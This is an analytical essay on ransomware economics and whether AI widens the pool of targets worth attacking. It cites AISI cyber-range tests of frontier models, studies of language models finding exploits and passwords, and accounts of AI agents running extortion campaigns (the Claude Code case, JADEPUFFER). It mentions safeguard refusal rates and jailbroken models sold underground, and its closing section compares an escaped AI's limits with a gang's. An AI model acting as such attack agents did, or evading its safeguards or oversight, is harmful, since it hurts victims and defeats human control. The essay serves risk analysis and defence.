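The timing suggests that the first two gangs didn't attack together by chance. Someone had been inside the company's network the previous December, about five months earlier. If two gangs had found the same opening independently and attacked at random times over those five months, the chance of their attacks falling within two hours of each other would be about one in 900. Sophos picked the case because it was strange, and strange coincidences do happen among thousands of attacks. But Sophos' *Laughter in the dark* gives a simpler possibility, that the December intruder was a broker who sold the access more than once. Brokers often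 do this, as Computer Weekly's *‘Coopetition’ a growing trend among ransomware gangs* notes. Two gangs that buy the same access will end up in the same network even if many other easy targets exist.

Repeat attacks have other causes too. In most of the cases Sophos studied, the victims had not properly fixed the weakness that let the first attackers in. About three months after LockBit attacked one company, a group called Karakurt used a back door LockBit had left to get in and steal data. A past payment can also attract new attacks.

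Collisions could in principle reveal how many easy targets there are, by the same reasoning that the Dutch researchers used to estimate the number of attacks. Suppose that 10,000 attacks a year fell at random on a fixed group of equally vulnerable organisations:

| Organisations in the group | Share of victims hit more than once in the year |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 23% |

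A reliable collision rate would therefore be very informative. In 2022, Sophos called its evidence that collisions were rising anecdotal, and nobody seems to have produced a proper count since. Even a good count would need adjusting, because resold access and unrepaired networks make the group of easy targets look smaller than it is, while victims who repair their networks make it look larger.

### Are criminals getting faster?

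Criminals rush to exploit new software flaws, and Rapid7 (2026) describes ransomware as a "speed-optimized access economy". This rush may also be a sign that easy targets are scarce, but criminals have a reason to hurry even when targets are plentiful, because they can't use a flaw against a system once its owner installs the update.

The speed of attacks is also a poor guide to how many vulnerable organisations criminals reach. They might attack 20 companies the day after a flaw becomes public and leave 10,000 others alone. The exploitation rate depends on the share of vulnerable organisations that criminals hit before the owners fix the problem.

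Most ransomware attacks do not start with a new software flaw. In a survey by Sophos (2026), exploited flaws caused 18% of ransomware incidents, down 14 percentage points in a year. Malicious email and phishing accounted for half, and stolen passwords for another 23%. Organisations remain vulnerable to convincing emails even after criminals have finished exploiting a recent flaw.

### More gangs and more victims

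If the supply of victims were fixed, more gangs would mean fewer victims for each. Check Point's counts of leak-site posts show no such pattern over the past two and a half years:

| Quarter | Victims listed | Active gangs | Victims per gang | Victims per gang outside the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 977 | 51 | 19 | 8 |
| January–March 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 30 | 10 |
| July–September 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 24 | 13 |

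The average number of victims listed per gang fell during 2026, but only because so many small gangs appeared. Gangs outside the top ten listed more victims each than before, even though there were many more of them. Of the 117 gangs in the latest quarter, 42 had never listed a victim before. That many newcomers would struggle to find victims if established gangs had already attacked most of the easy targets.

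Leak sites mostly omit victims that paid, so more names appear when more victims refuse to pay. The number of attacks has therefore probably grown less than the number of posts. The number of gangs is also a poor measure of the number of criminals, because some of the 42 new gangs may be experienced criminals under a new name, and nobody knows how many people work for each gang. Victims per criminal might have fallen even while victims per gang rose.

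Although victim numbers are rising, gangs earned much less per claimed victim in 2025 than the year before. Check Point Research expects this to force out gangs that cannot grow or improve. The number of gangs has since risen from 71 to 117, so this has not happened yet.

### Plenty of openings, few payers

Gangs are finding more organisations to attack and getting less money from each. This is what we would expect if they were running short of organisations that will pay, rather than organisations they can breach. Cl0p's Cleo campaign is the clearest example. It had hundreds of victims, but none of the victims among Coveware's cases paid.

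Coveware writes that the "pool of high-value, solvent victims" is contracting, and that criminals increasingly return to known victims or sell the stolen data to others. It gives no figures for how often they return. A shift to smaller victims might also suggest that large ones are running out. The median company in Coveware's cases in late 2025 had 200 employees, down 45% in one quarter. Corsin Camichel of eCrime.ch also sees gangs moving to smaller companies, which they assume will pay faster. The Record, however, attributes the rise in the median payment in 2025 to gangs focusing on larger victims. Coveware sees only its own clients, and a single quarter's change in their size is weak evidence either way.

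When fewer victims pay, criminals' time also becomes scarcer. If an attack takes 100 hours of work and half the victims pay, a gang works an average of 200 hours for each ransom. If one victim in five pays, it works 500. A gang with the same staff then has to attack more organisations to earn the same amount, which would fit the rise in victims.

Coveware attributes the shortage of payers to changes such as better backups and legal advice, which also affect organisations that no gang has ever attacked. The shortage therefore doesn't seem to have arisen simply because attackers have already hit everyone willing to pay. Payment rates can be low even when the exploitation rate is low, so they don't show that existing criminals would have hit most of a newcomer's victims.

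The evidence that some access goes unused and that gangs are overworked makes a low rate more likely than a high one, at least for organisations that are easy to breach. A new attacker seeking ransoms would face the same refusals to pay as existing gangs. But a hospital that refuses to pay still loses the use of its systems, so a shortage of victims willing to pay limits what an attacker can earn far more than the harm it can do.

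## Would AI make more targets worth attacking?

Whether a target is easy depends partly on how much it costs an attacker to breach. If AI lowers that cost, organisations that were never worth a gang's time become easy targets, and gangs have not already been attacking them. This is the main objection to the idea that criminals leave few easy targets for an AI.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make the most detailed case for it. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They consider a criminal who wants money and looks for flaws in software. To that criminal, an attack is worth:

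> profit per user × number of users affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

Suppose an attack on a program earns $50 from each user. If the attack costs $50,000 to develop, the program needs more than 1,000 users before the attack makes money. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the program needs more than 10. Programs with a few dozen or a few hundred users then become worth attacking, and there are far more of those than popular ones.

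Without AI, the cost of attacking less popular programs falls much more slowly than their number of users, because an attacker has to work out how a program functions whether it has a thousand users or a million. Carlini and colleagues think that a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with ten million, but nowhere near 1,000 times cheaper. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software, even though it is the best protected.

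A gang's costs also set a minimum ransom. In the earlier example, half of break-ins led to a completed attack, one victim in five paid and the affiliate kept 80%, so each break-in earned the affiliate 8% of a typical ransom on average. If each break-in costs $8,000, the attacks are profitable only against victims who can pay more than $100,000. If the cost falls to $800, the minimum drops to $10,000, which many small businesses could pay. But AI may not make every part of the work cheaper. If $3,000 of the $8,000 goes to negotiating and laundering, the minimum is still $37,500 even if the hacking is free.

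Carlini and colleagues also argue that criminals can tolerate unreliable AI. If a tenth of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only a tenth of the income. This is true when a failure has no further consequences, as when the attacker is looking for flaws in code on their own computer. But a failed attempt inside a company's network can alert the staff and ruin the attack.

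### Software that nobody bothered to attack

Carlini and colleagues tested their argument on Chrome extensions, which are small add-ons for the web browser. They picked 200 with fewer than 1,000 users each and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, read the code and report any flaws. It flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked those reports by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 for each serious flaw.

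That price doesn't include checking the reports. If checking each one took a person an hour at $50 (an invented figure), the total would be $2,970, or $990 for each serious flaw. An attacker would then have to make at least a dollar from every user to break even. Carlini and colleagues thought such attacks were still unprofitable in 2025. They note that companies with millions of users pay an average reward of only $501 to people who report this type of flaw.

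Carlini and colleagues expected the price of using a model to fall, and it was already falling quickly. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was better at finding passwords in a set of emails than the original GPT-4 and more than 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at launch. A model that could check its own reports would also save the hours people spend checking them. The profit per user is much harder to predict. Carlini and colleagues did not try to make money from the flaws, so their experiment shows what it costs to find flaws with a model but little about what those flaws would earn.

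Little-used software is one example of a wider problem. In *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, Manheim describes many systems as "secure by apathy", or full of security holes but safe because nobody bothers to attack them. The examples include unpatched email servers, internet-connected alarm clocks and toy drones. Hacking some of these would earn a criminal nothing directly, but a hacked fridge could give access to other devices on the same home network, including ones that people use for work.

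Criminals have put no pressure on the owners of these systems to improve them. Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to spend much more on security after a successful attack. An organisation that has never suffered one lacks this prompt, and each year without one makes its low spending seem justified.

If cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to attack targets that gangs now ignore, displacement falls sharply. In the earlier model with a high exploitation rate, a newcomer hit 66 organisations a year, and 22 of those attacks were additional. Suppose cheaper attacks add 10,000 targets a year, which existing criminals leave alone and owners fix at the same rate as the rest. The newcomer would hit about 196 of them a year, all additional. Its additional victims would rise from 22 to 218, and displacement across all its victims would fall from 67% to 17%.

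This lasts only until gangs use the same AI as the newcomer and go after the new targets too. If they exploited those targets as heavily as the old ones, easy targets would become scarce again and displacement would return to 67%, but by then criminals would be hitting twice as many organisations each year.

### What an AI attack costs

All of this depends on AI attacks being cheap. Marcus Hutchins argues in the MalwareTech essay that they cost more than human attacks. He bases this on a trial by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines with no defenders. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts.

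Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Hutchins puts the price at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, depending on how many tokens the model reads and how many it writes. That comes to roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success. Hutchins says a criminal could easily hire several people for the same money.

The success rate was already out of date when Hutchins published the essay in September 2026. By then, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. The higher success rate alone halves the cost per success.

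The price per attempt is probably much too high as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That is less than $1 per million tokens, while Hutchins's range works out to $25 to $125. Mythos Preview was a more expensive model, but much of the difference probably comes from discounts, because a model on a long task rereads the same material repeatedly and AI companies charge far less for repeated text. If Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus, an attempt would have cost about $425. With three in ten attempts succeeding, each success would have cost about $1,400.

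An attacker could also lower the cost per success by choosing when to abandon an attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* defines this cost as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Few attempts succeed if the attacker stops them all early, but letting them run too long wastes money on those that went wrong hours earlier. The cheapest limit lies somewhere in between, and may differ from AISI's fixed limit of 100 million tokens.

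Newer models have made the dispute over Mythos Preview's price much less important. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median costs as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

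| Model | Network | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | Undefended | 3 of 10 | $8,000–$42,000 (Hutchins's estimate) |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Undefended | 6 of 10 | $4,200–$21,000 (at Hutchins's price per attempt) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hardened | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 (median) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |

Even the low end of Hutchins's range is almost 50 times what GPT-6.2 Astra needed on a harder network. The figures for GPT-6 Astra exclude any unfinished runs, so its true cost per success may be somewhat higher.

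The "Zero Energy" network was still easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, AISI thinks the models could do better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

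In another test, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and an average success rate of 52% on tasks that tested evasion. The disagreement with AISI may be due to different definitions of "hardened".

Detection matters more to a ransomware gang than the price of tokens. Suppose a gang buys access for $439, the 2026 average, and spends $168 on AI. At the earlier odds, with no other costs, the attack is profitable against any victim who can afford to pay about $7,600. If defenders reduce the share of attacks that are completed from half to one in 20, that minimum rises to about $76,000. An organisation with no one watching its network could therefore become a much more attractive target than one of the same size with a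 competent security team.

Hutchins also makes an argument that does not depend on the price of AI. The usual routes through a company's network vary so little that an ordinary script could follow most of them, and criminals can already buy almost every stage of an attack as a service. If gangs have passed up the savings from automation for years, they may not rush to automate with AI either. This is a good reason to expect established gangs to change slowly, but it is weaker evidence about newcomers or about the unusual networks where an ordinary script would fail.

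### Can criminals get these prices?

AISI tested the OpenAI models with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, which criminals cannot simply do. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A criminal would need to get many requests past the safeguards to complete an attack, and could lose the account partway through.

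The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of its safeguards. These models are cheap, but until recently they were not very good at attacking whole networks. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models. GLM-5.2 completed only about 11 of the 32 steps on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

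Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did better in July 2026, completing the attack on the undefended network in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart. The best closed models, which their developers do not release for download, succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

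AISI estimated in the summer that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests the gap has roughly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer published the weights in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new test networks with stronger security, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. If the same delay applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, criminals could download an equally capable model between about March and June 2027. The delay could be longer, since AISI warned in the summer that open models might not repeat the latest jumps in ability.

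### Earning more from each victim

Criminals can also make more targets worth attacking by earning more from each one. Carlini and colleagues observe that attackers have had to choose between hitting a million people with the same crude attack and studying one rich victim closely, because studying a million people closely would take far too much labour. AI could do that work. In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had control of servers running five different web programs. Given the same instructions each time, it worked out how each program handled logins and altered it to record passwords.

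Several tests of this idea used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, but almost a third of the passwords it reported were wrong. A language model found over 600, and fewer than 5% of those it reported were wrong. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100.

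Translating some of the documents into ten languages changed the number of passwords the model found by no more than 6%, while the conventional tool found only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. This matters for gangs that steal databases in languages their members read poorly.

The models could also find secrets that no keyword search would catch. Given each employee's emails together, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified one employee who was having an affair with a colleague. Another model processed 680 recordings of Enron's phone calls and meetings for at most $15 and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. The Enron material has been public for more than 20 years, so parts of it may have been in the models' training data, which would make the test easier than analyzing newly stolen data.

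The cost of finding the affair shows why blackmailing individuals was not yet a viable business. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could find it reliably, and processing all the emails cost several thousand dollars, so a criminal would have had to collect at least that much from one person to break even. The cost of a search is easier to recover when extorting companies. If an affiliate receives $80,000 from each victim who pays, spending $100 to search the stolen files is worthwhile if it raises the chance of payment by more than 0.125 percentage points.

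Some gangs have started using AI to look for leverage in stolen data. Lyne and MacColl's RUSI commentary describes a gang called FulcrumSec that did this with a language model and used the results in its negotiation with the victim. Lyne and MacColl think AI may affect ransomware here first, since gangs already have more access and data than they can use. They say specialists could start to offer the method as a service if it brings in more money.

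AI may find more damaging files in stolen data, but that doesn't give victims more reason to believe a gang's promise to delete them. In the earlier example of the hospital supplier, a leak would cost £5 million and paying the gang made one 20 percentage points less likely, so paying was worth up to £1 million. If AI finds files that double the cost of a leak, paying is worth up to £2 million. But if victims come to believe that paying reduces the risk by only five points, it is worth at most £500,000, even with the more damaging files. Coveware's data on falling payment rates for stolen data suggest that victims are already losing trust, and AI would have to find a lot of damaging material to make up for that.

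Gangs could also sell the data to someone else. A criminal marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened in March 2026 to make money from data stolen in ransomware attacks, and gangs have kept years of such data. Resale would let them earn something from attacks on the majority of victims, who refuse to pay, and on organisations with valuable data but little cash. Suppose the affiliate earns $2,000 from the data of each victim who refuses. If four in five victims refuse, resale adds $1,600 to the $16,000 that an average completed attack earned in the earlier example.

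A busy market for stolen data could reduce ransom income, because victims have less reason to pay for deletion when a gang can earn more by selling the data after they've paid. Lyne and MacColl don't yet know whether marketplaces like Leak Bazaar will last, and stolen data has often been hard to turn into money. AI could help gangs find the few files in a huge collection that someone would buy.

### Defenders can use AI too

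Defenders can use the same AI models as criminals to find software flaws, then fix them. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, gives several examples from 2025. Google's Big Sleep found dozens of new flaws in open-source software, and seven teams in a US government competition found 54 flaws in four hours of computing time.

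Schneier and his co-authors describe how this might develop, though they call it speculation. AI would first help specialists find flaws, then become a routine service for companies, and then check new software before its makers release it. Eventually, organisations might find and repair flaws in the programs they run without waiting for the maker. That last step is risky, because a customer who alters a supplier's program may break it and may have to take the blame.

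Better tools for both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who reasoned that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but that any fixed piece of software has a limited number of flaws. A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them, and that the defender fixes everything it finds:

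| Each side's chance of finding any given flaw | Chance that the attacker has at least one unfixed flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

When attackers and defenders are both poor at finding software flaws, the attacker probably has none to exploit. As both get better, the attacker almost always has one, until the defender has found nearly all of them. Defenders may never get that far, because software keeps changing and each change can add new flaws. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that the balance currently favours attackers and may do so for some time.

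The table also assumes that a fix reaches everyone who needs it. An organisation that installs only half the fixes stays in the middle row, however good its suppliers' AI becomes. Its position may even get worse, because each published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to help attackers turn these clues into working attacks faster.

They call these slow movers "trailing-edge" organisations, meaning firms with old software, few security staff and little urgency about updates. Large companies can be vulnerable too. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax received a warning about a flaw in a program it used and began updating its systems almost at once, but its staff overlooked one old web application. Chinese state hackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had told the company to keep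 an accurate list of its systems and automate its updates, but it had not done so in time. A tool that finds flaws would not have helped much, because Equifax already knew about this one.

Organisations that use AI to watch for intruders face a similar delay. Hutchins cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike that put the average time criminals took to get from their first foothold to another machine or greater privileges at 29 minutes in 2025. An AI could read an alert within seconds, but if the organisation then needs half an hour to agree on a response and lock the stolen accounts, the average intruder will already have gained that further access.

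Well-run organisations will probably repair their weaknesses faster with AI. In the earlier model with a high exploitation rate, doubling the speed at which owners fix easy targets cuts the number of victims by a quarter. The organisations that remain exposed would increasingly be those whose systems no one looks after, and telling them about a flaw may achieve little. Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they had found to the developers of the browser extensions. Only one developer replied, and that developer fixed the problem.

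## How do criminals use AI now, and with what results?

If AI is making more organisations worth attacking, some victims of AI-enabled attackers should be ones that gangs used to ignore. Few attacks have been described publicly in enough detail to check this. Most of the details come from companies that sell AI or security products, and each company saw only part of what the criminals did.

### Seventeen victims and one criminal

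In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its AI coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and broke into networks. The criminal also let it choose which data to copy, work out ransoms from the victims' financial records and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic's account gives no figure for what the victims paid.

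Gangs were already doing most of this without AI, but the small number of people involved was new. Anthropic said that a campaign like this would otherwise have needed a team. If that is right, AI eased the shortage of skilled labour, which seems to limit gangs more than any shortage of access does.

Anthropic also described a criminal who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have made the software work without AI. But ransomware code was already cheap, so AI probably changed who could sell it more than what buyers could get.

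The same month, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program was an experiment by researchers at New York University and had no victims or income. It used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write parts of its code during an attack.

### The JADEPUFFER attack

The best-documented case is an attack from late June 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, a report for the cloud security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) calls it the first known ransomware operation that a language model drove "end-to-end". Sysdig named the attack's operator JADEPUFFER.

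The attack began on an internet-facing machine running Langflow, a free program for building AI applications. It exploited a flaw that already had a fix and that the US government's cybersecurity agency had listed as exploited more than a year earlier. The real target was a separate database server, whose weaknesses had been public since 2020 and 2021. There the AI encrypted 1,342 configuration items, the settings that other programs need to run, left a note demanding Bitcoin, and then deleted whole databases.

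The AI displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the settings by paying the operator. According to comments in the attack code, the deleted data was safe on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

Sysdig bases its case that an AI ran the attack mainly on the code. It recovered more than 600 separate pieces, many with comments explaining why each step was worthwhile, which people rarely write in code they will use once. When a login failed, a working fix followed 31 seconds later, which is very little time for a person to read the error, find its cause and write the fix.

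Clark told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The AI also used a database password that it had not found during the attack. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained the password in an earlier breach, but Clark's report says its origin is unknown.

Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks much of the coverage overlooked the human operator. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Walton points out that many reports use the operator's name for the AI, and warns that this encourages people to believe AI already chooses the targets of such attacks. Lyne and MacColl of RUSI go further and say a human oversaw every stage.

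Sysdig and its critics disagree less than the headlines suggest. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) reported that there was "no human at the keyboard", which may be true of the individual steps. The corrections came so fast that a person could hardly have approved each one, but someone could have watched the attack and stopped it. Sysdig could not see the AI's instructions, so it cannot determine how closely anyone supervised. Both sides agree that a human picked the victim, so we can learn little from this case about which victims an AI would pick for itself.

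### Why was there no key to sell?

Walton attributes this to an amateur operator who set an AI to encrypt a system without arranging to keep the key. The payment address in the note may also point to an amateur. It is the standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the AI may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, so Clark doesn't rule out that the operator controls it. Even if so, nothing connects those 46 bitcoin to this attack.

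Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026), an opinion piece, suggests that the operator deliberately left out the means of payment. Breaking in with stolen passwords and someone else's computers is fairly safe, but a wallet or an inbox can lead the police to its owner. A careful criminal might therefore rehearse the break-in first and add the payment system later. The piece compares the attack to NotPetya, a 2017 attack that looked like ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their data. It also argues that anyone careless enough to forget payment would have been careless in the technical work too.

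That last argument is weak when an AI does the technical work, because a model can carry out a competent break-in for an unskilled person who mishandles the business side. The piece also describes the Bitcoin address as permanently empty, which Sysdig's transaction data contradict.

The operator attacked again within weeks. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the second attack used a purpose-built program instead of improvised scripts. The program is designed so that whoever holds a private key can unlock the files, and the operator's note promised payment instructions and a key within 48 hours. The note gave the same email address as the first one, which suggests that the operator did want to hear from victims. These changes could mean that the operator had learned from a mistake or that the earlier attack was a rehearsal. A mistake seems likelier because it requires less planning.

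There was still no leak site or payment portal, and no evidence of stolen data. Sysdig reports no payment from either attack. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* says the operator's AI agents negotiated with the victim, but Sysdig's two reports mention only ransom notes.

The new program looks for about 180 file types, including trained AI models and the data used to train them. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one of these models costs $75,000 to $500,000. Mascellino (2026) explains in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* that a backup does not restore the weeks or months of training since the last copy. A company with a recent backup would lose much less.

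The second attack may not have hurt anyone. It hit the same Langflow machine as the first, and Clark mentions text "planted" there that the AI read and acted on. This suggests the machine was a decoy set up to record attackers, though Sysdig does not say so. A decoy would also explain why the machine still had the same flaw after the first attack.

### Duller uses of AI

Most criminals seem to use AI for much less than this. For example, Black Basta's members discussed ChatGPT in their chats, and FulcrumSec used AI to search stolen files. Arete (2026) also mentions criminals using AI to manipulate people and plan ransom demands.

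Some criminals use AI to prepare their tools. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI to build a system for testing malware against security software. Sophos linked this attacker to ransomware and data theft. Axios mentions two other cases from the summer of 2026. In one, a lone hacker used AI to attack cloud systems in 72 hours, when such an attack would normally have taken weeks. In the other, criminals used partly AI-written malware against financial organisations in Mexico.

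AI has not replaced the usual ways of breaking in. In July 2026, Sophos' *79 percent ransomware attacks originate from compromised identities* (2026) still listed stolen accounts as the most exploited means of entry. Sophos expects this to change somewhat as open-weight models get better at finding software flaws.

Hutchins's point that criminals can simply buy these services still partly holds, because a reliable supplier saves them the trouble of experimenting. But the distinction between buying services and using AI is fading. Axios reports that underground markets now sell AI hacking services and access to models with bypassed safeguards.

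Walton told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude or ChatGPT than open models, which take more expertise and computing power to run. Anthropic can look for crime among its own customers, but nobody can monitor a model on a criminal's own computer in the same way, so those cases are less likely to become public. Researchers also told Axios that many early AI-assisted attackers left servers exposed or forgot to remove prompts from their malware. Careless criminals are therefore probably overrepresented in the public record.

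### Does AI feature in 84% of attacks?

Surveys give a very different impression from these few cases. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covered a study by Semperis, a company that sells protection for login systems. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

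The CBS headline refers to attacks, but the 84% in the text is the share of *victims* that reported AI's involvement. The share of attacks involving AI could be very different, because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If every victim had been attacked twice and AI had featured in a random 60% of attacks, 84% of victims would have encountered it at least once.

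The 84% also seems to cover two different things. On the web page for Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, 40% of respondents say they were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and 44% say attackers exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84%, which suggests Semperis combined them. If so, more than half of the headline figure is about attackers exploiting victims' AI, which they can do without having any AI of their own.

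In a July 2026 survey by Proofpoint, which sells email security, 65% of organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack said AI had made it more effective (Palmer, 2026: *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). They mostly meant better phishing emails, impersonation and password theft. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) describes the victims as having "confirmed" this, but a victim can rarely tell who or what wrote an email. In 40% of cases the message looked so legitimate that the employee suspected nothing, but a fluent human could also write such a message. Proofpoint's own chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, said AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware", although it had improved the attacks that lead to it.

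Both surveys also found payment rates far above those that negotiators and tracing firms report, which is another reason to be careful with them. In Semperis's survey, 59% of respondents said their organisation had paid a ransom, and in Proofpoint's, 54% of affected organisations had. Part of the gap may come from organisations that suffered several attacks and paid once. But if the surveys reached unusual victims, their figures for AI may be unusual too.

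An earlier figure of 80.83% had even less evidence behind it. It came from a 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan business school and Safe Security, which sells AI-driven risk software. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that the paper offered no dataset and did not define an AI-enabled attack. The paper cited US government advisories that never mention AI, and its list of AI-powered threats included Emotet, a malware operation that police had dismantled years before. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and MIT took it offline within days.

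Beaumont also said then that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, and many people who deal with such incidents agreed. JADEPUFFER has since made that remark out of date. The cybersecurity firms in the autumn's Reuters survey linked a sharp rise in breaches to AI tools, but this was their opinion of the cause. None of these sources counted how many attacks in a representative sample involved AI, so the true share is unknown.

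### The usual targets, or new ones?

By early December 2026 nobody seems to have published a later ransomware case in as much detail as JADEPUFFER. The main public cases look like this:

| Case | Victims | Human role | Known income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | One criminal directed the campaign and left many decisions to the AI | No figure published |
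| PromptLock, 2025 | None | University researchers built it | None |
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | One database server's owner | Chose the victim and supplied the servers | No payment reported |
| JADEPUFFER, July 2026 | Possibly only a decoy | Supplied a new program and servers | No payment reported |

So far, AI-enabled attackers seem mostly to have hit the usual easy targets. JADEPUFFER's victim had left a database open to the internet with weaknesses that had been publicly known for years. Criminals were attacking such databases long before they had AI agents. Clark compares the ransom note with notes from older campaigns against the same kind of database, in which the operators used one contact address for thousands of victims.

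The 17 organisations in the Claude Code case are harder to classify because Anthropic did not name them. Without their revenues, it is impossible to tell whether some were too small to interest a gang. Gangs often attack hospitals and public bodies, but religious institutions are a less obvious choice.

Even if all 17 were ordinary easy targets, other criminals might not have attacked them. In the earlier model, existing criminals would eventually have hit about 11 of the 17 at the high exploitation rate, but only one or two at the low rate. Because gangs appear to have more access than they can use, one person who can now do a team's work may add many victims without finding a new kind of target.

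There are also early signs of new targets. Conor Sherman, Sysdig's chief information security officer, told Axios that attackers now try things they might not have gone after before. JADEPUFFER's second program targets trained AI models for ransom, although the way in was the same old flaw. Zero-days would bring a bigger change. The Next Web reports that someone used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which Google found before anyone could use it widely. A criminal with a supply of these could breach organisations that install every update on time, and would face little competition for them from gangs that depend on known flaws.

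## Would an escaped AI face the same market as a gang?

A person chose JADEPUFFER's victim and would have received any ransom. An escaped AI would have nobody to do this for it, and might have no use for a ransom anyway. The argument that criminals leave few easy targets for an AI assumes that it would go after the same victims as a gang and face similar limits. Some of those limits would be much looser for an escaped AI, and others much tighter:

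| | Gang | Escaped AI | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Skilled people, who take most of each ransom | Computing power | Helps |
| Running many copies | Has to recruit and pay more people | Can start more copies if it has the computing power | Helps |
| Fear of arrest | Members can go to prison | Defenders can shut it down but not jail it | Helps a little |
| Reputation with victims | Often a known name | None | Hinders |
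| Receiving cryptocurrency | Easy | Easy | Makes little difference |
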